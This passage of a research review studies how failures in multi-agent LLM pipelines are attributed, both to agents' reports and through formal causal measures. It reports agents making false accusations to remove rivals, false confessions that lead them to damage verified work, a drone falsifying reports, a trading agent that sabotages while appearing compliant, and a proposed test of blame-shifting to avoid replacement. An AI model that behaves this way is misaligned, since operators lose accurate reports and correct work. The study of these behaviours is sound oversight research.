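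The two Claude models damaged work more often than they accepted blame. In 59% of the runs in which Claude Opus 5 did damage, it had first cited the evidence that the work was correct. GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar when an accuser blamed a website's security certificate for an error. It recognised that the site needed the certificate for encrypted connections and that there was no replacement, but removed it from the configuration anyway.

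Where the accusation appeared also mattered. When it was part of the project's standing context, agents accepted it and damaged the work in 39.7% of runs. A mistaken report may therefore do more harm once someone saves it in a pipeline's shared notes, because later agents may treat it as fact.

These results seem to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that models judge their own work too leniently. But nobody challenged the models' work in that experiment. A model may overrate its work until somebody objects, and then abandon it.

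Agents can also adopt other people's mistakes as their own without being accused of them. When users gave agents misleading advice in *XYEval* (2026), the agents' use of first-person phrases such as "I think" more than doubled. The agents often presented the user's suggestion as their own hypothesis, so anyone who later read their reasoning could blame them for the user's idea.

A readiness to accept blame corrupts attribution as much as a readiness to shift it, because a confession is useful only if innocent agents rarely make one. Suppose that one of four parties caused a failure and that each is equally likely to be responsible. The operator accuses one agent, and it confesses. If guilty agents always confess and innocent ones do so with probability q, the probability that the confession is true is

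1 / (1 + 3q).

This is 90% with Claude Sonnet 5's rate of 3.5%, 45% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 41.0%, and 33% with Qwen 3.5 9B's 68.7%. The last figure is not much higher than the 25% the operator started with. The figures may differ in ordinary work, since Mao and colleagues designed their accusations to be hard to refute.

A false confession can also create a second fault. In the invoice example, suppose the operator passes the payer's complaint to an agent that maintains the currency tool. If that agent accepts the blame and changes a conversion that was already correct, the pipeline will pay the wrong amount even when the reader gets the invoice right, and the operator will have two faults to untangle.

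Mao and colleagues told agents to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. For GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, this rule reduced false confessions from 39.4% to 17.3% of runs and damage from 41.9% to 13.2%. Blocking irreversible actions when the transcript showed signs of a false confession reduced damage to 10.8%. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that denied everything and changed nothing would score perfectly on both measures. The experiment does not show whether these safeguards would make agents slower to admit and repair faults they did cause.

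### How agents explain each other's behaviour

An agent may sincerely accuse a peer because it has misread the peer's behaviour. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model, initially unaware of each other, had to rewrite the same program in different programming languages. Every model tested soon assumed that its peers were obstructing it on purpose, when they were following incompatible instructions. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents realised this, apologised for their own hostile actions and asked a human to intervene. An agent reporting before that point would have blamed its peers for a conflict caused by the operator's instructions.

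Anthropic also tested whether agents could detect false claims by peers. An agent made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Many pipelines lack this overlap. Newer models did better. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

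Agents that share their assessments can end up scapegoating, which means that several of them blame the same innocent party. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked all the agents in a failed run, including the one at fault, to assess themselves and their peers and then vote privately on the culprit. When the agents voted without seeing one another's assessments, the group beat a single outside judge in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. When they read one another's assessments first, they were less accurate and tended to converge on the same culprit, often the wrong one. Letting them question each other did not restore the lost accuracy.

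The voting rule also gives extra weight to confessions, on the theory that an agent knows its own work best. In a system with seven possible culprits, a vote against oneself counts for 0.75 and a vote against one other party counts for about 0.61. With models that readily accept false blame, this could lead the system to blame the wrong agent, because an innocent agent's confession would outweigh another agent's correct accusation.

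### Motive, error or assigned role?

To show a motive, an experiment should change what an agent gains from an accusation while keeping what the agent knows the same. This follows from Ward and colleagues' test of intention, which checks whether the agent would still have made the statement if doing so had not served the suspected purpose.

Ye and Steinhardt provide the best evidence of motive, because their badly trained agents wrote about using reports to remove rivals. But the rate of false reports did not change significantly with the number of competitors. False reports may help an agent however many rivals it has, or the models may not adjust their strategy to the level of competition. The bad training may also have made the agents more likely to misbehave in general. And since these agents were attacking rivals rather than covering up a particular fault, the experiment shows false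 accusation for gain, which is not quite the same as blame shifting.

The drone's false reports also fit a motive, but that motive came from the prompt, which instructed the drone to maximise its own score. Huang and colleagues did not test the drone without that objective, so some of the wrong values may have been plain errors.

The models in Li and colleagues' experiment had nothing to gain from either answer. Only their assigned role changed, so the prompt caused the inconsistency. Conformity is enough to explain the mistaken votes in *POIROT*, and Anthropic's agents seem to have misunderstood their peers. The agents that confessed falsely also had no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

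A more direct test could use the invoice pipeline, with the payer making the mistake this time. The researchers would show the payer clear evidence of its own error and ask it for a report. In half of the runs, they would also tell it that the operator will replace whichever party caused the overpayment. If the payer blamed the currency tool more often in those runs, it would probably be doing so to avoid replacement.

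## What happens when an investigator relies on agents' reports?

After a failed run, an operator will often give the agents' reports to an auditor, typically another language model, and ask where the fault began. Two experiments from 2026 tested how well this works, using failures whose origin the researchers already knew. In one, the auditor mostly repeated whatever the agents suspected. In the other, the agents usually found the culprit by voting more often than an outside auditor did, and they were most reliable when each voted before seeing the others' opinions.

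### Reports against documents

Arslan simulated a supply chain with six links, from certifying raw materials to receiving the goods at a shop. One agent handled each link and filed a report on it. In each of 480 cases, a program planted one defect at one of the first five links. Arslan excluded the sixth because no later agent could have noticed a defect there. The defect was either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. Each case also had a matching version without the defect.

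The simulation passed paperwork along the chain but not the agents' comments, so the agents could not influence one another. An agent that raised an alarm named the type of anomaly and a suspected origin, and described the problem in its own words. The auditor, Qwen3-30B, then had to name the link where the defect had entered, using either the filed reports or the underlying documents. Arslan ran the chain once with GPT-4.1 mini as all six agents and once with Claude Haiku 4.5.

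With GPT-4.1 mini agents, the auditor was right in 26.0% of cases when it read the reports and 63.9% when it read the documents. An auditor that always named the same link would be right in 20%. With Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, the auditor's accuracy was nearly the same with the reports (63.2%) as with the documents (63.3%).

The agents' suspicions explain the difference. GPT-4.1 mini agents blamed the first link for 95% of missing records, wherever the records had gone missing. To measure how much such accusations reveal, Arslan calculated the mutual information between the auditor's answer and the true link. Identifying one of five equally likely links takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and an auditor that always gives the same answer provides none. The auditor's answers carried 0.065 bits when it used the GPT-4.1 mini reports and 1.073 when it used the documents. In the Claude runs, they carried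 0.809 bits with the reports and 1.057 with the documents, so relying on reports lost some information there too, despite equal accuracy.

In 95% of cases, the auditor working from reports named a link that at least one agent had suspected. Arslan sorted the GPT-4.1 mini cases by whether any agent had suspected the right link, and in 59.5% of them none had. In those cases, the auditor found the true origin 4.1% of the time from the reports, which is worse than random guessing, and 60.3% of the time from the documents.

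### Deleting the suspected origin

Reports and documents differ in many ways, so this comparison cannot show what misled the auditor. Arslan therefore deleted only the clause "Suspected origin: step N" from the reports. In the table below, a suggestion counts as right if at least one agent named the true link.

| Agents | Their suggestion | Accuracy with clause | Accuracy without | Change in points |
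|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Right | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

The auditor had the same observations in both versions, so the stated conclusion must have caused much of the harm. It did not cause all of the harm, because 45.2% is still well below the 60.3% the auditor achieved with the documents. A second run that shuffled the two versions together gave nearly the same results, which rules out the possibility that the provider had changed the auditor's model between the two original runs.

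Whether an operator should delete the clause depends on how often the agents are wrong. If they are wrong in a share *w* of cases, deletion changes accuracy by

41.2*w* − 14.7(1 − *w*) points.

This is positive when *w* exceeds 14.7 / (41.2 + 14.7), or about 26%. The GPT-4.1 mini agents were wrong far more often than that. For the Claude agents, the threshold is about 25%. They were wrong in about 27% of cases, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel.

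The threshold is only approximate, because the 95% interval for the loss runs from 4.9 to 25.5 points, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from roughly 10% to 40%. An operator can estimate *w* before any real failure by planting faults in a test copy of the pipeline and counting how often the agents accuse the right party. Arslan suggests keeping conclusions in a separate field that the operator can hide from the auditor and show to others who find it useful.

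The harm persists with stronger auditors. When the agents had suggested the wrong link, GPT-5 was right in 5.0% of the GPT-4.1 mini cases with the clause and 28.1% without it. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 13.5% with it and 52.5% without it. But when the suggestion was right, deleting the clause also reduced these auditors' accuracy more, by 30.0 points for one and 17.5 for the other, which puts the threshold above 30% for both.

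In a simulated software delivery chain, by contrast, deleting the agents' suggestions raised accuracy by 47.7 and 61.1 points where the agents were wrong and had no significant effect where they were right. The reports there contained enough other evidence for the auditor to find the origin of the failure without the suggestions.

Before collecting the data, Arslan had pre-registered a different hypothesis, that agents told they shared responsibility for raising alarms would detect defects less well than agents with individual responsibility, and that the gap would widen as more companies took part. The data did not support this for either model. The clause deletion was an exploratory follow-up, and exploratory results are more likely to be flukes. However, Arslan fixed the protocols for the GPT-5 and Sonnet 5 tests and for the software chain before collecting their data, and the gain appeared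 in all six comparisons.

### False alarms and leading questions

Arslan also tested the auditor on the clean twins, where nobody was at fault, and told it that a defect might or might not exist and that "none" was an acceptable answer. The auditor never accused anyone in the 7,996 clean cases where every agent had stayed silent. Where an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with GPT-4.1 mini agents and 62.6% with Claude agents.

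The second figure comes from only 281 cases because Claude agents rarely raised false alarms. But it is higher than 40.4%, the share of Claude cases with a real defect in which the auditor named anyone. An agent's complaint was therefore more likely to lead to an accusation than a real defect was.

The operator's question can have a similar effect. An earlier version of the prompt stated that somebody had introduced a defect, and the auditor accepted this false premise in 62.3% of the silent, clean GPT-4.1 mini cases and 83.3% of the Claude ones. The auditor was also less accurate at finding real defects in the GPT-4.1 mini chain with this leading prompt (26.0%) than with the neutral one (38.2%). Operators should therefore check that an agent caused the problem before asking which one did.

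### Why honest agents can look evasive

Arslan also checked whether agents protect their own company, and at first sight they do. With six companies in the chain, GPT-4.1 mini agents correctly traced 6.1% of defects that had entered at their own company and 37.2% of those that had entered elsewhere. The figures for Claude agents were 18.5% and 63.8%.

However, when each company owns one link, an agent whose company is at fault is always at the link where the defect entered. It sees the defect in its incoming material and reasonably concludes that someone earlier in the chain introduced it. Agents further down the chain have a different view.

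To separate the effect of company loyalty from that of position, Arslan looked at runs in which one company owned all six links, so no agent had another company to blame. Accuracy one link after the defect still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where the defect had entered. At matching positions, accuracy was about the same whether one company or three owned the chain (for example, 97.7% and 97.6%, or 16.4% and 17.3%). Position, rather than company loyalty, therefore explains the pattern.

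An operator who only counts how often agents blame others could make the same mistake. The agent closest to where the failure began may look the most evasive because it has the most misleading view of what happened.

### Letting the agents vote

POIROT, the protocol in which Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had agents vote on the culprit, has five phases:

1. A separate model reads a description of the system and lists the components in which a failure could start, including software, hardware and people.
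2. Each agent privately reviews its own part of the log. It assesses its own work, records observations about other agents with supporting evidence, and lists any suspects.
3. The agents read a summary of everyone's assessments and question one another.
4. Each agent votes in private. It may name several components or none.
5. A program adds up the votes.

To find out which phases help, the researchers had agents vote at four points: from the log alone, after writing their own assessments, after reading everyone's assessments, and after the questioning. They compared the results with a single outside auditor that ran on the same model and read the whole log.

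They used the Who&When benchmark of failed runs and a new one called BLAME, which contains two simulated systems. In the first, three clinical agents plan robot-assisted walking therapy for children with cerebral palsy. Up to five faults can occur at once, and they can come from an agent, the robot's sensors or a pushy parent. The second is a trading firm with twelve agents and 15 possible sources of failure. Its planted faults include a news analyst that invents a corporate scandal and a supposedly cautious analyst that argues for maximum risk. An answer is correct only if it names every faulty component and no others.

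The lead of independent votes over the single auditor, which held in all nine combinations of model and test, was statistically significant in eight. The trading results show what each further phase did to accuracy:

| Model | Single auditor | Vote from log | After own assessment | After reading all assessments | After questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 83.3% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
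| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 37.3% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% |

In the trading firm, GPT-OSS 20B gained the most from writing an assessment. Its agents named an average of 7.6 of the 15 components when they voted straight from the log, but only 0.5 when they assessed their own work first. After the assessment, more than half cast an empty vote, and nearly all the votes that named a component were correct.

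The comparison with the single auditor somewhat favors the vote, because the program that counted the votes knew how many culprits to return and the auditor did not. Voting after self-assessment also used about 5 to 23 times as many tokens in the two BLAME systems. With that many tokens, an operator could take a vote among several independent readings by a single auditor, which might close part of the gap. Still, some of the margins are large (50 points for GPT-OSS 120B in the trading firm), and knowing the number of culprits does not bias the comparisons between phases, because that information was the same in every phase.

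The program's extra weight for confessions made no difference in these tests, because equal weights would have produced the same verdict every time.

### Herding onto a conspicuous suspect

In the trading firm, sharing the agents' assessments lowered the scores of DeepSeek and GPT-OSS 120B by 49 points each. The cause was a harmless oddity in a data feed, which the researchers had chosen to leave in place. The feed supplied company results from after the simulated date, so the fundamentals analyst, which reports on company finances, appeared to cite results from the future. Most agents mentioned this in their assessments, although it was unrelated to the planted faults.

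When voting alone, an agent usually named the problem it considered most serious, which was nearly always the planted fault. After reading the others' assessments, it kept that suspect and added the one everybody had mentioned. This happened in 82% of GPT-OSS 120B's votes and 36% of DeepSeek's. Most of the suspicion fell on the market analyst with GPT-OSS 120B and on the fundamentals analyst with DeepSeek.

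An invented example shows why this is so damaging. Suppose seven of twelve agents name the real culprit and two name the fundamentals analyst, so the culprit gets the most votes. If all twelve end up naming the analyst and nobody withdraws a vote, the analyst leads by twelve to seven. The group now blames an innocent agent, even though no agent has changed its mind about the culprit. With DeepSeek, the group blamed the fundamentals analyst in at least 16 of 17 trials for four of the six planted faults, all of which belonged to other agents.

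Ties may explain part of the collapse. After sharing, all twelve DeepSeek agents cast identical votes in 55% of cases, and the average vote named two components. If every agent names the same two components, those components tie, and a program that must return one culprit may pick the innocent one. An operator would learn more if the program reported the tie.

The agents' summary encouraged herding because it listed each agent's suspects and ended with a "cross-agent consensus" of components that several agents had flagged. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues propose removing the consensus list or asking each agent for a single root cause, but they have not tested either change.

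Questioning recovered some of the lost accuracy for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS 120B, but both remained well below the accuracy of their independent votes. It also cost far more, because each exchange resent an agent's full session. In the clinical system, questioning lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points for all three models, as agents ended up blaming components that were working properly.

Without a conspicuous decoy, sharing assessments had no significant effect on accuracy in the clinical system or on Who&When. But unanimous votes became more common in all nine combinations, which makes voting less useful. If eleven voters each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 75% of the time, compared with 60% if they all make the same errors. On Who&When, reading the assessments raised the share of GPT-OSS 120B agents'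 votes that were exactly correct from 20% to 36%, but the group's accuracy did not improve significantly.

The decoy also misled the outside auditor, which blamed the fundamentals analyst in 36 to 68 of the 85 trials in which another agent was at fault, depending on the model. Conspicuous anomalies can therefore mislead a lone reader, and sharing opinions spreads the mistake to agents that would otherwise have avoided it.

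### Separating observations from conclusions

The two experiments used agents' accounts differently, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether those accounts are useful. POIROT's successful version had agents reach their conclusions without seeing one another's, then counted each conclusion as one vote. Arslan's auditor read the agents' conclusions before reaching its own. When POIROT's agents read shared conclusions before deciding, their accuracy fell too, at least where those conclusions pointed to a decoy.

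Forensic laboratories face a similar problem. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) argues that a second examiner who knows the first one's result cannot independently verify it. For this reason, an Oregon court in 2024 excluded testimony about a verification of firearms evidence. Dror also warns of double counting. If a DNA examiner knows that an eyewitness has identified the suspect, the court may hear the eyewitness's opinion twice, once from the eyewitness and again as part of the DNA result. An auditor that agrees with an agent in a pipeline may likewise be repeating the agent's own opinion.

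Dror's remedy is to control the order in which examiners see information. A fingerprint examiner, for example, should document the print from the crime scene before looking at the suspect's. An operator could similarly show the auditor only the agents' observations, record the verdict, then reveal the agents' conclusions and record any change. The auditor would still benefit from correct conclusions, and the operator would see how much the conclusions changed the verdict, although neither experiment tested this procedure.

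Collecting conclusions privately is not enough if the agents share a bias. Arslan's GPT-4.1 mini agents never saw one another's reports, yet nearly all of them blamed the first link for missing records, so a private vote would almost always have picked that link. The agents could have left the suspected origin blank but almost never did. POIROT, by contrast, told agents that finding nothing wrong was "a valid and useful answer", and many gave it. The models and tasks differ too much to attribute this difference to the wording alone, but an invitation to abstain is easy to add.

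Warning the auditor is a weaker safeguard than withholding the conclusion. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges that received a faulty record along with the original texts missed faults they could have found in the texts. Three of the four judges caught most of these missed faults when they were warned that the record was incomplete, or when it was given less authority. But their false alarms also rose again, to about the level they had reached with the texts alone. These judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing the two on each point.

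An operator also cannot rely on the auditor to separate observations from assertions. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to investigate runs from the logs and label the evidence they cited. The models named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, but they overstated the share of their evidence that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. The reporting format therefore has to separate observations from assertions. In the invoice example, the tool's input and output would go in one field and the payer's suspicion of the tool in another.

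This separation works only if the observations are true. A deceptive agent could invent a tool result as easily as a suspicion, and hiding its conclusion would leave the false evidence in place. The agents in both experiments had no incentive to lie about what they had seen, and most of the faults were planted in simulations. Arslan tested two models as reporting agents, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested three as voters.

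In the planted fault that most resembles sabotage, one researcher in the trading firm was supposed to make the best case for an investment but undermined it while appearing to do its job. Even independent voting identified this agent in only 12% of trials with DeepSeek, 24% with GPT-OSS 120B and none with GPT-OSS 20B.

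## When is an agent the cause of a failure?

In the experiments on auditors and voting, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the faults themselves. An ordinary failure has no answer set in advance, so when several agents make mistakes in the same run, someone has to decide which mistake counts as the cause. Researchers have used at least three definitions of the cause, and in the invoice example they do not all lead to the same agent.

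### Three ways to pick the decisive step

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake in a failed run a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action would have made the run succeed. The test leaves every earlier step unchanged and lets the later steps adjust.

In the invoice example, the reader's misreading and the checker's omission were both decisive, and the reader gets the blame only because the convention is to count the earliest decisive error. Applying the definition also takes a lot of judgment. The three experts who annotated the failed runs were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations.

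The definition says that later steps adjust "to ensure correctness", but it is vague about what this means. Suppose the payer had also sent the money to the wrong account. If we assume that every later agent acts correctly, fixing the reader's error is enough to make the run succeed. If the later agents instead do what they really would have done, the money still goes to the wrong account. Fixing only the payer's error doesn't help either, because the amount is still wrong. On this stricter reading, the run has no decisive error, even though it contains two serious mistakes.

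*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes a failure to the earliest step after which it was inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent misses it, so the checker is at fault under this definition. If the pipeline had no checker, the reader agent would be at fault for the same misreading.

In their slightly different formal version, failure is inevitable once every feasible continuation of the run fails. A payer that happened to find the amount odd could have refused to pay, so, taken literally, this version means failure was not inevitable until the money left. The version in words avoids this result by counting only agents with an explicit responsibility to check, so its definition of cause already depends on a notion of duty. Annotators applied the definition fairly consistently. Their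 first, independent labels scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) gives a third definition. The paper studies pipelines in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor works out its own answer from the proposal, and a critic reviews the result. It defines the origin of a failure as the earliest mistake that no later stage repaired. By this definition, the origin is again the reader. But if a second agent had corrected the figure to 1,250 and a third had changed it back to 12,500, the origin would be the third agent, because the second had repaired the reader's mistake.

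Barrak tested three models in eight line-ups on 673 multiple-choice questions. Every stage answered the same question, so a program could check each stage's answer against the key. Planners' error rates ranged from 0.79% of runs (Gemini 2.5 Pro on coding questions) to 40.49% (GPT-4o on exam questions). Barrak concludes that most unrepaired failures began with the planner.

The planner's error rate alone cannot establish that the planner caused a failure. On the exam questions, GPT-4o made 213 errors in 526 runs as planner, but the reported accuracies imply that only 84 of the 526 runs ended in a wrong answer. Later stages must have corrected at least 129 of the planner's errors, though they sometimes introduced errors too. As executor, GPT-4o corrected a wrong answer in 2.28% of cases and made a right answer wrong in 1.33%. The corresponding figures for a Claude Sonnet model were 10.01% and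 0.25%.

The rule needs a correct answer for every stage, which real pipelines rarely have. It also treats all wrong answers alike. If the planner chooses B, the executor chooses C and the correct answer is A, the rule blames the planner even though the executor rejected the planner's choice.

Each of the three definitions identifies only one culprit. But the reader misreads invoices and the checker does not check, so an operator who repairs only one of them will still have a faulty agent. Theories of causation allow an outcome to have more than one cause.

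### Where the but-for test fails

Under the usual legal test, an act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. This test gives a sensible answer in the invoice example, where the misreading and the missed comparison both count as causes.

The test fails when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose the company releases a payment as soon as either of two approver agents accepts it, and both accept the inflated amount. Either approval alone would have released the money, so removing one would not have stopped the payment. The test therefore counts neither approver as a cause, although nobody else approved the payment.

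The but-for test also breaks down when one cause pre-empts another. Suppose the first approval releases the money and a second arrives a minute later. The first approval caused the release, but the test doesn't count it as a cause because the second would have had the same effect. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates this with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, but most people would say Suzy broke the bottle.

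For omissions, the test has the opposite problem and finds too many causes. Neither the checker nor the currency tool compared the amount with the purchase order, and a comparison by either would have prevented the loss, but nobody expects a currency tool to read purchase orders. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), which describes an auditing system for groups of AI agents and robots, therefore treats an omission as a possible cause only if a duty required the missing act. The operator's list of duties then affects which causes an auditor can find, before anyone asks who broke a duty.

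### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl extended the but-for test to handle such cases. They describe a situation using variables and equations for how each variable depends on the others. For the invoice, let R = 1 if the reader misreads the amount, C = 1 if the checker skips the comparison, and L = 1 if the company overpays. The overpayment requires both mistakes, so L = R × C.

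Under the version that Halpern published in 2015, a set of events X caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The events in X and the outcome all happened.
2. There is a set W of other facts, possibly empty, such that changing X while holding W at its actual values would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, the second condition is the ordinary but-for test. The reader's error passes it, because setting R to 0 makes L = 0. The checker's omission also passes it.

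When two approvals are simultaneous, changing one doesn't stop the payment, whatever the auditor holds fixed, but changing both does. The two approvals together are therefore the cause, and each is part of it. The third condition keeps irrelevant events out of X, such as an email that one approver sent at the same time.

To distinguish the early approval from the late one, the model needs variables that record which approval released the money. The late approval released nothing. If the auditor holds that fact fixed and removes the early approval, no payment occurs, so the early approval was a cause. If the auditor removes the late approval instead, the payment still occurs under every choice of W, so the late approval was not a cause.

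Earlier versions of the definition let an auditor set W to values that never occurred, for example by supposing that Billy had not thrown. Halpern's modified definition allows only the values W actually had. This gives better answers in several standard puzzles, but Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. The result also depends on which variables the model includes. Without the variables that record which approval released the money, the early and late approvals would look identical.

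Applying the definition can take a lot of computation. Halpern proved that deciding whether even a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large model. But Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2020) showed in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* that for many team plans, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

### Degrees of responsibility

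An agent either is a cause or isn't, but some causes seem to matter more than others. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern compare two elections with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six could have changed the result alone. If the vote is 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered. They define a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party. Each winning voter scores 1 in the close election and 1/6 in the unanimous one.

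Du and Chen use a form that fits the modified definition:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (|X| + |W|).

Here, |X| is the number of events in the minimal cause and |W| is the number of facts held fixed. A party that appears in several minimal causes gets the highest of its scores, and a party that appears in none gets 0.

For the reader, X contains only the misreading and W is empty, so the score is 1/(1 + 0) = 1. The checker also scores 1, because correcting its omission alone would have prevented the loss. When two approvals are each sufficient, X contains both, and each approver scores 1/(2 + 0) = 1/2. When one approval comes early and the other late, X contains the early one and W contains the fact that the late one released nothing. The early approver then scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 and the late approver scores 0.

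The scores in these three cases add up to 2, 1 and 1/2. Each score measures how close the outcome came to depending on one party, and an outcome can depend fully on several parties at once, so the scores are not shares and need not add up to 1. An operator who rescaled the reader's and checker's scores to 50% each would no longer see that repairing either one alone would have prevented the failure.

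The scores have some awkward consequences. In one of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60. If 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish, the second company is not a cause, because the first company's pollutant would have killed them anyway. Halpern notes that the law would typically still treat the second company as a contributor.

An agent can also lower its score by being more determined to do harm. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, imagine an assassin who has two opportunities to poison a glass of water and uses the first. If the assassin would not have tried again, the score is 1. If the assassin would have used the second opportunity, preventing the death requires holding a second action fixed, and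 the score falls to 1/2. Similarly, an agent that would have retried a forbidden payment would look less responsible than one that would have given up. The researchers solve this by leaving the agent's own actions out of the count for W, which restores the score to 1.

Triantafyllou and colleagues raise another problem that matters for agents that read each other's messages. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. The modified definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death because, with the poison held fixed in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water. The researchers therefore require that the cause and the facts held fixed, taken together, contain nothing superfluous. This excludes the bodyguard's choice, because changing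 the assassin's choice alone would have saved the victim. In a simulated card game, correcting for this and a related problem changed the players' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change was between 50% and 112%, depending on the scoring method.

### Dividing the loss with Shapley values

Some disputes do call for shares, for example when two vendors must split a refund. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a total among the parties. Imagine correcting the parties' behaviour one at a time and crediting each with the additional loss that its correction prevents. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For n parties, this is

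Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (Δ(S with i) − Δ(S)),

where the sum runs over all groups S that exclude party i, and Δ(S) is the loss that correcting group S would have prevented.

The company overpaid by 12,375 dollars. Whichever correction comes first, the reader's or the checker's, prevents the whole loss, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders assigns each of them 6,187.50 dollars of the loss. If either of two approvals would have been enough to cause the loss, the first correction prevents nothing and the second prevents all of it, so the split is again even.

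| Case | Degrees of responsibility | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
| Reader misreads, checker skips the comparison | 1 and 1 | 50% and 50% |
| Two approvals, each sufficient | 1/2 and 1/2 | 50% and 50% |
| Early approval releases the money, late one follows | 1/2 and 0 | 50% and 50% |

The Shapley shares don't show whether one repair would have been enough. They also assign half the loss to an approver whose message arrived after the money had gone, because the calculation uses only the results of corrections, not how the payment happened.

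Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) raise further objections in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They studied average performance over many runs, but their points also apply to a single loss. One objection is that the Shapley value can blame a party for more of the loss than it could have prevented. It assigns each of the two approvers half the loss, even though neither could have prevented any of it alone.

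Their other main objection is that the Shapley value can create bad incentives. It can raise an agent's blame even when the agent improves the team's result and everyone else behaves as before. In their simulation, one agent steered across a grid, and a second could override it for a penalty, using a prediction of what the first would do. The second agent performed best when its prediction was accurate, but its Shapley blame was lower with some inaccurate predictions. Training agents to minimise this blame could therefore make them perform worse.

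Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no method can always make the charges add up to the loss, treat equal contributors equally, charge nothing to parties that contributed nothing, and never charge a party more for improving. Charging each party the loss it could have prevented alone meets every condition except the first. This method charges the reader and the checker the full 12,375 dollars each, which totals twice the actual loss, and charges the two approvers nothing.

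The researchers' own method, average participation, never assigns more than the total loss and satisfies a weaker version of the incentive condition, but it can leave part of the loss unassigned. If the two approvers are the only parties, it assigns one sixth of the loss to each and leaves the remaining two thirds unassigned.

Incomplete evidence makes over-blaming more likely. When the researchers estimated agents' behaviour instead of assuming they knew it exactly, a Shapley value based on their best estimate typically assigned an agent too much blame. They could prevent this by giving each agent the lowest blame compatible with the evidence, but this assigned less blame overall. That may be acceptable to an operator who mainly wants to protect innocent vendors.

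### Cause without fault, and fault without effect

A responsibility score does not show that an agent did anything wrong. The payer's transfer was also a but-for cause of the overpayment, because no money would have left without it. The payer got no score in the calculation above only because the variables described departures from correct work. With a variable for the transfer, the payer would score 1. If the payer's only duty was to pay approved amounts, it caused the loss without breaching that duty.

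By contrast, if the late approver had a duty to check the amount and accepted it without reading it, it breached that duty, but the breach had no effect. An operator still has good reason to correct the approver's behaviour before the next invoice.

Du and Chen therefore report four findings separately, following the law of negligence: which duties applied, who breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted. Their system calls an agent culpable only if it breached a duty and that breach was a cause. It also flags agents that faithfully passed on what they received. In the invoice pipeline, the reader and the checker could both be culpable if the operator had registered a duty to read amounts correctly and another to compare them. Without a registered duty, the system would find no breach, even if the agent had been careless.

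Blame also depends on what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the responsibility an agent should have expected before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the checker believed that the reader misread one invoice in 50. Skipping the comparison would then cause an overpayment in 2% of cases, so the checker's degree of blame is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. If the company's records showed that the reader misread one invoice in five, and the checker should have known this, its degree of blame is 0.2. The result can depend heavily on whether blame is calculated from what an agent believed or from what it should have known. Chockler and Halpern also leave out the agent's intentions and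 the alternatives open to it, so neither of their measures is enough to determine moral responsibility.

### When the design is at fault

Sometimes the best repair is to something other than an agent. Suppose the company never gave the checker access to the purchase orders. The checker could not have made the comparison, and every definition that returns a single agent would return the reader. A causal model can include the missing access as a separate variable. If the checker would have used the access properly, the missing access scores 1, the same as the misreading. Whoever designed the pipeline had the duty to provide that access.

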